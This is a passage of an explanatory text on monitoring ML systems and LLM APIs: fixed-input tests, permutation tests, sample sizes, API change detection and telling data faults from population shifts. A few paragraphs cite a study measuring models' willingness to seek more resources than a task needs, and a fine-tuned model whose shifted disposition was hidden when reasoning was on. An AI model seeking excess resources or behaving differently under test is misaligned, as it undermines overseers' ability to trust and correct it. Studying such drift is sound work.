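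*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) describes what went wrong with Google's flu model. To build it, Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the CDC and kept the terms that matched best. With so many candidates, some were bound to match by coincidence, and many things besides flu peak in winter. Searches about high school basketball fitted the flu data well because the season is also in winter. The engineers removed those terms by hand, but they could not be sure of finding every term that tracked winter instead of flu.

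As long as flu came in winter, search terms related to flu were hard to tell apart from terms related to winter. In 2009, a new strain of H1N1 flu caused a pandemic that began in spring, and the model missed it. Lazer and colleagues call the original version "part flu detector, part winter detector". A check against earlier winters would have supported the model, and the problem became clear only when an outbreak came outside winter.

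Google revised the model later in 2009, but from August 2011 the model overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. In early 2013, its estimate was more than double the CDC's. One popular explanation was that alarming news reports, an external cause, had led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues doubted that this could account for two years of overestimates, and thought changes to Google's own search engine were a more likely cause. Google had started suggesting additional search terms in June 2011, and in February 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could have led people to make more flu-related searches without any increase in flu.

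The search engine supplied the model's data, so these were internal changes, but in the search counts they would have looked like a change in the public's behaviour. Outsiders could not confirm the explanation because Google had not published the search terms it used.

The errors also varied with the time of year, so a monitor with a seasonal baseline could have treated part of them as normal. A comparison with the CDC's delayed figures was more informative. Lazer and colleagues found that a simple projection from those figures was more accurate than Google Flu Trends, and combining the two was more accurate still.

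## How can the model be tested apart from its traffic?

When traffic differs between two periods, a change in the mix of customers could always be the reason. A *fixed-input test* rules out that explanation because operators send the same stored inputs through the system at two different times and compare the outputs. Tschisgale and Wulff's repeated physics question was a test of this kind.

Suppose the bank saved 10,000 payments from October with their scores, and scores them again in December. Its fraud model is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same score, so the bank can compare the scores one by one. Differences in the seventh decimal place may come from rounding on different hardware. But if even one payment scored 0.12 in October and 0.48 in December, something inside the system has changed, and the bank doesn't need a significance test to confirm it.

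The change may still be intended. If the fraud team lowered the threshold, the stored payments will get the same scores as before but more flags. The bank should therefore store both scores and flags, and check any difference against its record of planned changes.

The inputs must include everything that reaches the model. If the bank replays an October payment with the customer's December spending history, the score may change because the customer has since been buying gifts. A chat assistant has the same problem if its instructions contain today's date or if it searches the web before answering. Operators have to save the history, the date and the search results with the request.

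### Files, replays and old versions

The easiest check is to compare files. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code that almost certainly changes if even one character of the file changes. If the model file has the same hash as in October, its contents are the same. The bank should also compare the threshold, the code that computes the model's inputs, and the versions of the software libraries. For a language model, it should also compare the standing instructions and the settings for random word choice. The hashes should come from the servers that answer customers, because one server may still run last year's version even if the archive holds the right file.

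Matching files don't guarantee matching behaviour, so the next step is to replay stored requests, which can also help locate a change. Suppose the bank stored both the raw payment records and the inputs its pipeline computed from them. If the stored inputs still produce the old scores but the raw records don't, the change is in the programs that compute the inputs.

Replaying October's payments would not reveal the app version that sends amounts in cents, because the October records are in euros and the fault occurs before a record reaches the bank. The bank could find the fault by making a €60 test purchase through each version of the app and checking the recorded amount.

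Operators can also run the old system next to the new one. Both receive every live request, but customers see only the current system's answers. Live requests include new products and new kinds of customer that a stored set lacks. Because both systems receive the same request, any difference between their answers must come from the systems. However, if both read from the same broken data feed, they can give the same wrong answer.

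The last variant restores the old version for a random share of traffic. Suppose the bank updated its fraud software on 1 November and suspects that the update caused part of the rise in flags. It assigns 10% of its customers at random to the old version. It assigns customers rather than payments so that someone whose payment is blocked can't retry it through the other version. Both groups contain the same mix of Christmas shoppers, so a difference in their flag rates shows the effect of the update.

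| Flagged by the old version | Flagged by the new version | Part of the 0.31-point rise due to the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1.31% | 1.31% | None |
| 1.20% | 1.31% | 0.11 points |
| 1.00% | 1.31% | All of it |

With a million payments in the month, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 0.04 points if payments are independent, so the bank could tell these three cases apart. The middle row would match the 0.11 points left after subtracting the usual seasonal effect. Unlike that subtraction, the experiment needs no data from earlier years, but it does need an old version that still works with today's data and has no dangerous security holes.

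### When the same input gives different answers

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and even when it doesn't, rounding errors can change its answers. A single changed answer therefore doesn't show that the model has changed. Operators have to collect many answers in each period and compare the distributions of a measure such as answer length or correctness.

A *permutation test* does this without assuming that the numbers follow a bell curve. Suppose an operator sends a chat assistant the same prompt four times in October and four times in November. The October answers are 210, 225, 232 and 241 words long, and the November answers are 188, 195, 204 and 215 words long.

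1. Calculate the difference between the averages. October's is 227 and November's is 200.5, a difference of 26.5 words.
2. Put all eight answers together and ignore their dates. If nothing has changed, any four of them could equally well have been the October answers.
3. Divide the eight answers into two groups of four in every possible way. There are 70 ways to choose which four answers count as October's. Calculate the difference between the averages for each.
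4. Count how many of these differences are at least 26.5 words in either direction. There are four, including the original, so the p-value is 4/70, or 5.7%.

Eight answers are too few for a firm conclusion. Even if every November answer had been shorter than every October answer, the p-value would have been 2/70, or 2.9%. With 20 answers per period, there are more than 137 billion possible divisions, so a program tries several thousand random ones instead of all of them.

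The test is valid only if the answers are interchangeable when nothing has changed. Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so ten answers to each of 100 prompts are not 1,000 independent observations. The program should keep each prompt's ten October answers together and its ten November answers together, and decide at random for each prompt whether to swap the two sets.

Readings of the same model can also differ between servers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) studied how extra training changes two small models' behaviour, such as their willingness to seek more resources than a task requires. Readings of one unchanged model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances. If all of October's answers came from one server and all of November's from another, a permutation test could detect a difference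 caused by the servers rather than by a change in the model over time. Operators can reduce this risk by spreading their requests over many hours and days in both periods.

Comparing two samples from the same period also checks the test itself. Kaplan put every question to each version of a model twice, so the true difference between each version's two samples was zero. On the questions about resources, the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, which is the number expected by chance.

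Operators can test free text that has no right answer by measuring features of the writing. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had each of five OpenAI models write 2,000 fictional reviews, along with news stories and tweets. They compared features such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary, using the KS test with a Bonferroni correction. The method could tell the models apart, but they differed in size and ability, so the result is weaker evidence that it would catch a small update.

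### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose a chat assistant normally answers 90% of test prompts correctly, and its operators want to notice a fall to 88%. If they use a 5% significance level and want an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of prompts they need in each period is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For 90% and 88%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,800 prompts per period.

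| Fall in accuracy | Prompts needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 90% to 89% | 14,700 |
| 90% to 88% | 3,800 |
| 90% to 85% | 680 |
| 90% to 80% | 200 |

A team that tests 200 prompts before and after an update will probably miss anything smaller than a 10-point fall.

The formula assumes that the two periods' results are independent. If operators use the same prompts both times and compare the results prompt by prompt, they may need far fewer prompts. Suppose 3% of answers change from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right. The net fall is still 2 points, but about 780 prompts are enough. If the model is less consistent, and 6% change from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, the number rises to about 2,000.

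Kaplan calculated the smallest change that each comparison could detect with 80% probability. With 30 questions in six wordings each, that change was about 3 points for a model that gave the desired answer about 95% of the time. For models that gave it 63% to 85% of the time, the smallest detectable change was between 6.5 and 11 points, because their answers varied more.

A result of no significant change should come with an estimate of how large a change the test could have missed. In one of Kaplan's comparisons, a retrained model scored 1.2 points lower than the model it was compared with, and the 95% interval ran from 3.2 points lower to 1.4 points higher. An operator who can tolerate a 5-point fall could accept that result, but one who can tolerate only 2 points would need to test with more questions.

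If a rare fault affects 1% of requests at random, the chance that n requests all avoid it is 0.99^n. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so a test with 299 requests has about a 95% chance of triggering the fault at least once. The payments in cents made up 0.31% of the bank's traffic, so a test would need 965 payments drawn from current traffic to have the same chance of including one.

The choice of test prompts depends on which requests the fault affects. If a faulty server handles 1% of traffic, an operator can send the same prompt 299 times. If the fault affects 1% of topics, repeating one prompt would test only one topic, so the operator needs 299 different prompts drawn at random from real use.

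The operator must also recognise the fault when it appears. A wrong score from the bank's deterministic model is easy to spot. But if a chat assistant normally fails on 5% of prompts, 299 prompts would produce about 15 failures without any fault, and one or two more caused by a fault would look like chance.

### A different answer or a worse model?

A fixed-input test can show that a model's answers have changed, but whether they have become worse depends on how operators score them. An early test of ChatGPT's models caused a public argument about such scoring. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The March version correctly judged whether numbers were prime 84.0% of the time, and the June version 51.1%. The average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4 because the June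 version did not follow the instruction to reason step by step and answered only yes or no.

The blog post *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* disputed many readers' conclusion that GPT-4 had become less capable. It objected that the study measured behaviour, which providers regularly change through fine-tuning (extra training after the main training), and that a model may keep an ability without showing it in response to a particular prompt. The study's first version had used only prime numbers. The bloggers tested 500 non-prime numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", while the June version almost always guessed "not prime". On a test made up only of primes, this change looks like a collapse in ability.

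The 84.0% and 51.1% come from a revised version of the study, which added 500 non-primes, so the imbalance can't be the whole explanation. But the bloggers excluded non-primes with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all non-primes between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The March version may have done well on the easy non-primes and no better than chance on the rest.

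The blog post made a similar objection to the programming test. The June version added text around its code, and the study counted an answer as a failure if it could not run exactly as written. The study did not check whether the code itself was correct, so part of the apparent loss of ability was a change of format. The extra text is still a problem for a company whose software runs the model's answers directly. Operators can distinguish a change of format from a loss of ability by scoring each answer both as it arrives and after removing the extra text.

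OpenAI had also labelled the two versions as different, so the study showed how much successive versions can differ. It did not test for unannounced changes to a single version.

### What a passed test leaves open

If the 10,000 stored payments get the same scores and flags as before, the bank can rule out most changes to the model file, the threshold and the code that those payments passed through. Several kinds of fault could still be present.

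A fault may affect only inputs that didn't exist in October, such as a new type of gift voucher. The stored set contains no vouchers, so a program that misreads them passes. The bank could add November's vouchers to the set, but it has no October outputs for them, so it would have to run the old version on them or work out the right answers by hand.

Test requests may also take a different route from customers' requests. Engineers often send them from inside the company to one data centre, while customers' requests come through several apps and regions. A routing fault that sends some customers' requests to wrongly configured servers, as happened to some users of Anthropic's Claude in 2025, may never affect the test requests. Tests that always run at night can miss faults that appear only under heavy load.

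Long sessions are hard to replay. A chat assistant might work well for ten messages and lose track after fifty, and a stored set can miss this because it consists mostly of single questions. Operators can store whole conversations, but the user's later messages respond to the old answers. If operators keep the old answers in place, they test each step separately and can't see how errors build up. If they use the new answers, the user's stored replies may no longer make sense.

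Detecting a rare hardware fault takes either more test requests or requests sent to specific servers. If one server in 200 is faulty and each request is equally likely to go to any server, 299 requests have only a 78% chance of reaching the faulty one. Sending a few test requests directly to every server is more reliable.

Test settings can also hide a change. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model on medical advice, 75% of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers to the questions about resources were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning turned off, the same model gave the desired answer 30 points less often. An operator who tests with reasoning on and then turns it off to save money could miss a large change.

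Stored scores, like a seasonal baseline, can contain an old fault. If the fault was already present in October, comparisons with October won't reveal it. To find it, the bank needs either test payments whose correct scores it can establish independently or a reference from before the fault began.

The earlier calculation of what a pass is worth relied on an assumption that the test catches 70% of faults. Operators can estimate the real share by deliberately breaking a copy of the system. Kaplan did this by varying the proportion of harmful advice in the training data. The bank could convert some amounts to cents, freeze a data feed or install an old model on one server, and count how many of these faults its test finds. The estimate would cover only the kinds of fault that somebody thought of.

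### Testing a model that another company runs

A business that rents a language model can only send it requests and read the answers, so it can't inspect the model's files or restore an old version. Regular testing with ordinary benchmarks can be too expensive. One project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because the testing cost $5 a day.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper test. Before a language model picks a token, it gives every possible token a probability, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones. The test sends the single letter "x" many times in each of two periods and asks for one token in reply. It repeats the request because log-probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same. For each token, the test calculates the average log-probability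 in each period and takes the absolute difference between the two. The mean of these differences across tokens is the statistic for a permutation test.

To measure the test's sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small models, some with only one step of extra training. They scored each method by its AUC, here the chance that an altered model produces a larger difference than the unchanged original. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain. At GPT-4.1's prices, sampling once an hour for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

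The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which providers offer a model) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models whose files are public, which users might expect to be more stable. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, so the number of false alarms is unknown. But the criteria were strict, because a change counted only if the difference between one day and the next was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

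The method works only where providers return log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the endpoints that responded did so. The method can't distinguish a new model from new server software. It also misses changes that affect only later tokens, such as a setting that makes answers shorter. A monitor that compares each day with the one before could miss a gradual change.

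*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that needs only the text of the answers. It uses *border inputs*, which are prompts for which two tokens are so nearly tied that rounding errors determine which one the model picks, even with random word choice turned off. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, so the model then picks the same token every time.

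To find border inputs, the method sends very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then sends five of them 50 times each as a reference, and three times each at every later check. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, three requests will all give the same answer 25% of the time, so one prompt would be a poor detector. The chance that this happens for all five prompts is 0.25^5, or about 0.1%.

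On altered versions of nine small models, the method reached an AUC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing method that used only text cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. The researchers found border inputs on 102 of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public log confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests for one Mistral model to a different model. The trial counted only changes with at least four days of stable results before and after, so it would have missed a fault fixed within a day or two.

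Both methods are sensitive enough that a harmless hardware change could set them off. They are most useful as a lightweight first alarm that triggers a larger accuracy test. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes another monitor for continuous use, which sends the same prompts to every endpoint and accumulates evidence with e-values.

Customers who buy access to a model through a reseller can compare the reseller's answers with those from the official service. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five multiple-choice prompts, such as a request to pick a number at random, because models differ in which answers they give most often. A check sends each prompt 50 times and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced. For each of these models, more than 99.5% of the check's results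 were correct when the reseller supplied either the advertised model or one of 15 others. However, different settings can cause a false alarm, and a dishonest reseller could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the real model.

Even a careful external test may not reveal why a model shifted. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested the same dated version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and a year later. Each run included 5,400 requests to decide how much to invest in a startup. The business pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied, and matching hashes confirmed that both runs used identical prompts. The extra investment for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. A third run five weeks later gave 0.38, which suggests that the fall was larger than usual variation between runs.

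The statistical evidence is mixed. A joint test of nine effects of name and university found a significant change (p = 0.005), but no single effect changed significantly in the strictest analysis, which allowed for differences between individual names and for the number of tests. The 2025 run also didn't record which model the provider reported using. Facchini concludes that responses under this model name changed, but can't say whether OpenAI altered the model or the way it ran it.

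Facchini had tested three other models in 2025 but could not repeat the test on any of them. Providers had retired two, and the third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used.

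## How can a data fault be told from a change in the population?

Replaying stored payments tests the programs they pass through, but not whether today's payments enter the system correctly. If a new version of the bank's app sends amounts in cents, replaying October's payments still produces their original scores, while the new records show a rise in spending. The bank then has to find out whether its customers are spending more or the amounts are being recorded incorrectly.

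### True values and recorded values

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest and colleagues separate the true values of a model's inputs, X, from the recorded values that the model receives, X*. For the €60 pair of shoes, X is 60, and X* is 6,000 if the app sends cents. A population change alters how common the true values are, or how they relate to the outcome. A data fault alters P(X*|X), the probability of each recorded value given the true one. Operators see only X*, and

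P(X*) = the sum over all true values x of P(X*|x) × P(x)

so a change in either factor can shift it.

Their example is a music-streaming service with a model that predicts churn, or which subscribers will not renew. One input is how much each user has listened recently. To compute it, a program joins two tables by matching each user's identifier to a list of listening events. Recorded activity falls if users listen less. It also falls if the identifiers stop matching, because the join fails and the program fills in zero.

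The two cases can look similar, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users normally listen to nothing, and 60% of these inactive users churn, compared with 5% of active users. The model predicts churn for everyone whose recorded activity is zero. It is wrong about 40 inactive users who stay and 45 active users who leave, so its accuracy is 91.5%.

A month later, 280 of every 1,000 users have a recorded activity of zero. Perhaps 180 more users have stopped listening and are now as likely to churn as the other inactive users. Or perhaps the join failed for a random 20% of users, which wiped out the activity of 180 of the 900 active ones. A mixture would also fit, since 190 inactive users and a join that fails for 11% of users give a count of 280. No statistical test on recorded activity alone can tell these cases apart, however much data the service collects.

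| | Users listen less | The join fails |
|---|---|---|
| Users with zero recorded activity | 28% | 28% |
| Users who churn | 20.4% | 10.5% |
| Churn among users with zero recorded activity | 60% | 24.6% |
| Model's accuracy | 85.2% | 75.3% |

Here the fault does more damage than the population change, but the service won't know that until the outcomes arrive.

### Two estimates from the same records

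Operators can try to estimate a model's current accuracy from older records whose outcomes they already know. Two common methods do this, each suited to a different kind of shift.

*Importance weighting* gives more weight to old records that resemble the new ones. An old record's weight is the share of current records with its values divided by the share of old records with those values. Users with zero activity get a weight of 0.28/0.10, or 2.8, and the others get 0.72/0.90, or 0.8. The 85 old errors per 1,000 users become 40 × 2.8 + 45 × 0.8 = 148, for an estimated accuracy of 85.2%. This estimate is correct if users are listening less. But the method assumes that records with the same values have the same chance of churn as before. A failed join breaks that assumption because most users recorded with zero activity are then active listeners who will probably stay.

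*Optimal transport* pairs new records with old ones so that the total distance between the pairs is as small as possible. Each new record then gets the outcome of the old record it was paired with. In the example, 100 of the new zeros pair with old zeros, and the other 180 have to pair with previously active users, only nine of whom churned. The estimate is 247 errors per 1,000 users, an accuracy of 75.3%. This is correct if the join fails, because the fault changed the records but not the outcomes.

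The new records are identical in both cases, so each method gives the same estimate both times and is right only once.

Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, use optimal transport for problems such as specks on a camera lens, which change a picture of a handwritten digit but not the digit itself. They prove that if the outcome probabilities of paired records differ by at most ε, the estimated error rate is off by at most 2ε. For a user who has stopped listening, the probability of churn rises from 5% to 60%, so ε is 0.55 and the bound is 1.1, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. They also cite proofs that nobody can estimate performance without outcomes if the shift could be of any kind.

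Leest and colleagues tested both methods on real churn data. They simulated a behaviour change by drawing more of the less active users, and a join failure by setting activity to zero for a random half of users. They estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted churners who really churn with the share of actual churners the model finds. The table gives the mean error over 30 draws.

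| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only when its assumption held. When it didn't hold, the service would have done better to assume that nothing had changed. Assuming no change was also the best of the three options when both changes happened at once, probably because the two changes pushed the score in opposite directions and partly cancelled out.

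### Reproducing both changes

Leest and colleagues propose to reproduce each change separately on the old records.

1. Find out from the pipeline's own logs which operation changed, and by how much. For example, joins failed for 20% of users.
2. Reproduce the fault on old records with known outcomes, by setting the activity of a random 20% of users to zero.
3. Estimate the population change from data that the fault did not touch, and weight the old records to match.
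4. Run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.

In the example, the service can look at the 800 users whose join succeeded. If 80 of them, or 10%, have no activity, listening habits haven't changed, and steps 2 and 4 give the correct accuracy of 75.3%. This check works only if the failures are unrelated to what users do. If the join fails mostly for people who signed up recently, the 800 users may not represent everyone.

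The same procedure can estimate how much a repair would help. Suppose that 28% of users really are inactive and the join also fails for 20% of users. Accuracy is then 72.2%, and repairing the join would raise it to 85.2%, a gain of 13.0 percentage points. Among last month's users, the same repair would have gained 16.2 points, because more of them had activity data that the failed join could remove. So operators should estimate the gain for the current population.

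The main experiments used twelve public datasets from the TableShift benchmark, along with churn, taxi-trip and loan-default data. The datasets already contained population differences, and the researchers added six kinds of fault, including missing values, outdated data and changed calculations. This table gives the mean error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when values were missing.

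| Method | TableShift | Churn | Loan default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 3.38 | 13.45 | 6.71 |
| Importance weighting on all recorded inputs | 2.55 | 4.87 | 1.80 |
| Optimal transport | 5.79 | 6.27 | 1.61 |
| Reproduce only the fault | 2.69 | 12.32 | 5.60 |
| Reproduce only the population change | 2.54 | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| Reproduce both | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.46 |

Reproducing both changes usually gave the smallest error for other faults and scores too, with a few exceptions. For example, when values were missing from the loan data, assuming no change gave the best estimate of the F1 score. For repairs, accounting for the population change lowered the average error in every combination of data, fault type and score. With missing values in the churn data, it cut the error in the estimated accuracy gain from 1.55 to 0.87 points.

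These results support the claim that operators should treat the two sources separately. They are weaker evidence that operators could do so during a real incident, because the researchers created the faults and gave the method information about which ones were present.

### Faults that nobody has noticed

The researchers relaxed that condition in another experiment, with four faults at once and only some of them identified. An unidentified fault stays in the data used to measure the population, so the method counts part of its effect as a change in the users. Average errors fell steadily as the number of identified faults rose. With at least one fault identified, the method estimated current performance better than importance weighting on every dataset and score. The experiment didn't test what happens when an engineer identifies the wrong fault.

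In a simulated twelve-week run of the churn model, the size of a fault poorly predicted its harm. The simulation included five faults in data that was already shifting, and true outcomes arrived only after 37 days. In week 6, the join to the user-profile table failed for a large share of users, but repairing it would have gained little, and a changed table of payment types mattered more. In week 9, correcting the units of money amounts was the most valuable repair, and the method ranked it first. Without the population adjustment, the method would have estimated that this repair did slight harm. By week 12, refreshing the outdated listening data would have lowered the F1 score.

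The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the churn rate nearly doubled. The fall was in the data before the researchers added any faults, and they don't know its cause. Weighting can reproduce a change in the kinds of users, but if similar users become more likely to churn, their records may not show it until the outcomes arrive.

### What the pipeline can record

The first step of the method works only if the pipeline keeps notes on its own operations. The table lists five kinds of note.

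| What the pipeline records | Fault it can reveal | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a value was missing before a program filled it in | A field that has gone blank | A wrong value instead of a missing one |
| Whether each join found a match | Identifiers that no longer match | A match with the wrong user |
| The age of the stored data that the model read | A refresh job that has stopped | A job that runs on time but copies old data |
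| The version of the program that computed each input | An update that changed a calculation | A change in another company's data |
| The raw values behind each input | The same raw values now give a different input | Raw values that were wrong on arrival |

Operators have to compare these notes with what is normal for that day or hour. Data from a weekly refresh are always several days old by the end of the week, so Leest and colleagues compare the age of a snapshot with its usual age on the same weekday. For systems that process events continuously, they compare the delay with the usual delay at that time of day.

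A flag for missing values also makes importance weighting more reliable. In *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) study cases where the rate of missing data changes because of record-keeping while the underlying facts stay the same. If each record shows which values are missing, the problem reduces to covariate shift, which importance weighting can handle. A zero from an inactive user and a zero from a failed join are then different inputs, each with its own churn rate. But the old records must still include some failed joins, because weighting can only adjust the influence of records that are already there.

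Zhou and colleagues prove that if values go missing at random without such flags, the linear model that was best on the old data can do arbitrarily worse on the new data than a model that always predicts the average.

Version labels are most useful during a gradual rollout, when old and new versions of a program run side by side. If the pipeline also stores the raw values, engineers can check whether both versions turn the same raw values into the same input. Differences between the two versions' customers don't affect this comparison. Engineers can also recompute the current inputs with October's program and compare the results one by one.

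Many teams have some of this information but don't use it when an alarm goes off. In Leest and colleagues' focus groups, one practitioner said the team tracked configuration versions, but "no one goes ahead and automatically correlates it" with shifts in the data. Another team found that an input was arriving empty only because the model was handling far fewer requests than usual. A third had an automatically generated diagram of every step from source table to input, and could see at once which filter had removed the missing records. A team without such a diagram spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a similar problem.

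Practitioners also look at how a shift spreads across subgroups. In one incident, predictions shifted for every subgroup of customers, though in different directions, and the team took this as an early sign of an internal fault. The cause was an outage in a service the system relied on. But a national holiday can also affect every subgroup, so a broad shift justifies checking shared components first but doesn't prove that one has failed.

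### Evidence from outside the pipeline

The music service could answer much of the question by checking how much audio its servers sent. That amount would fall if users were listening less, but not if only the join had failed. Audio traffic is a *negative control*, a quantity that one suspected cause would change and another would not.

The comparison can also show that a fall has more than one cause. If recorded listening fell by 20% and audio traffic by 5%, a change in listening habits probably explains only part of the fall. The service would still have to check that nothing else, such as a new audio format with smaller files, affected the traffic.

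The bank can use the shops' own sales figures or the number of payments per customer as a negative control. Christmas shopping should raise both, while an app that sends amounts in cents changes neither. A negative control must not depend on the suspected component.

Leest and colleagues use a similar idea to choose the data for measuring the population. If the listening data are out of date, a user's age and country can still be correct because they come from another table. If the age distribution has also shifted, the outdated listening data can't be the whole explanation. But a stable age distribution is little evidence about listening, because the same people may have lost interest.

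*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) combines such checks into a search procedure. Engineers first draw a map of what affects what, from events in the world through the data pipeline to the final decisions. When an alarm goes off, they find the part of the system where the shift first appears and look for a fault there. If the shift is already present in the data entering the pipeline, they test whether an outside event, such as a service outage, explains it.

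At that entry point, internal and external causes look alike. Recorded activity reflects real activity only while the recording works, so engineers have to check the recording before using it to show that users changed. The procedure therefore allows the verdict "Cannot Determine" for shifts that no known fault or outside event explains. That is more honest than treating every shift without a known fault as natural. But according to the paper, engineers can rule out internal faults if a shift stems from an external change, which is the single-cause fallacy. The paper proposes the procedure but doesn't test it.

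### Dividing a drop in performance

When outcomes arrive, operators can measure how much performance fell and try to estimate how much each cause contributed. But a method that uses only recorded values can wrongly attribute the effect of a data fault to a change in the population.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate the effect of new inputs from the effect of a new relationship between inputs and outcomes. They can compare that relationship only for inputs that occur in both periods, so they construct a shared mix of inputs. If a kind of record has share p in the old data and q in the new data, its share of the mix is proportional to

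p × q / (p + q)

The shared mix gives the most weight to records that are common in both periods. In the churn example, 15.6% of this mix has zero recorded activity. The method then moves from the old data to the new data in three steps and measures the change in error rate at each step, here in percentage points.

| Step | Users listen less | The join fails |
|---|---|---|
| From the old mix to the shared mix, with the old error rates | 1.9 | 1.9 |
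| From the old error rates to the new ones, on the shared mix | 0 | 5.5 |
| From the shared mix to the new mix, with the new error rates | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Total rise in errors | 6.3 | 16.2 |

The first and third steps measure the effect of the inputs. If the join fails, they add up to 10.7 points, about two thirds of the total drop, even though no user has changed. A team that attributed those points to a change in its users would leave the join broken. The 5.5 points in the second step are a warning, because a change in the mix of users can't produce them on its own. But they could also come from a real change in how likely similar users are to churn. Cai and colleagues list changes in measurement error, user behaviour and unrecorded factors as possible causes of such a result.

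A zero in the second step doesn't rule out a data fault either. If a faulty filter removes every record from older customers, the mix of customers changes while the relationship for everyone else stays the same.

The method gave sensible results in tests where the causes were known and the data were recorded correctly. Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who has a job, deliberately leaving out education. Accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The method attributed 6.3 of the 8.4 points it divided up to a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. When they instead trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on all ages, the method attributed 17.2 points to inputs that were rare or absent in training, and almost nothing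 to the other steps.

*Shapley attribution* can divide a drop in performance among more than two causes. In game theory, it is used to divide a team's winnings among the players. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, treat each part of the process that generates the data as a player. For every possible combination of parts, they estimate how performance would change if only those parts had changed. Each part's contribution is the average difference it makes when added to a combination of the others.

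Suppose again that users listen less and the join also fails. The model's error rate is 8.5% with neither change, 14.8% if only listening falls, 24.7% if only the join fails, and 27.8% with both. The failed join adds 16.2 points if it is counted first and 13.0 if it is counted second, an average of 14.6. The change in listening adds 6.3 points if counted first and 3.1 if counted second, an average of 4.7. The two averages add up to the total rise of 19.3 points.

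This calculation treats the join as a separate player, which is possible only if the service has recorded when the join failed. Zhang and colleagues assume that analysts know which variables affect which and can observe all of them. They show why the direction of cause matters with two simple processes, one in which the input causes the outcome and one in which the outcome causes the input. A shift in the cause produces the same drop in performance in both, so analysts can't tell from the size of the drop which variable changed first.

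In their hospital example, a model trained on intensive-care patients in the US Midwest did worse in the South. The researchers had deliberately removed some older patients from the Midwestern data, and the method attributed 29.5% of the rise in prediction error to the difference in age. Training on additional older patients then reduced the performance gap between the regions by 36.6%. This shows that the method can find a known population difference, but the test did not include a broken data pipeline.

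### Finding the suspect among thousands of inputs

Large systems have too many inputs to investigate each one after an alarm. Meta's advertising models use thousands of inputs from hundreds of data pipelines. *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta narrows the search. The company replaces one input at a time with a default value and measures how much the prediction changes, which shows how strongly the model relies on that input. It does this for about 10,000 examples from before the alarm and 10,000 from during it. Engineers then examine the 30 inputs whose importance changed most.

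The comparison rules out several other explanations. Both sets of examples go through the same saved copy of the model on separate hardware, so neither a corrupted copy nor a faulty server can cause the difference. The earlier examples come from the same hour of the previous day because the researchers found that comparing with the previous hour picked up ordinary daily changes.

In 11 test cases, most of them simulated, the method ranked 15 of 22 corrupted inputs in the top 30. A simpler method, based on the correlation between inputs and predictions, found seven of the 20 it could be applied to. Some of these faults barely changed the model's output. In one case, the researchers deleted the most recent half of the entries in a list used as an input, and the average prediction changed by only 0.02%.

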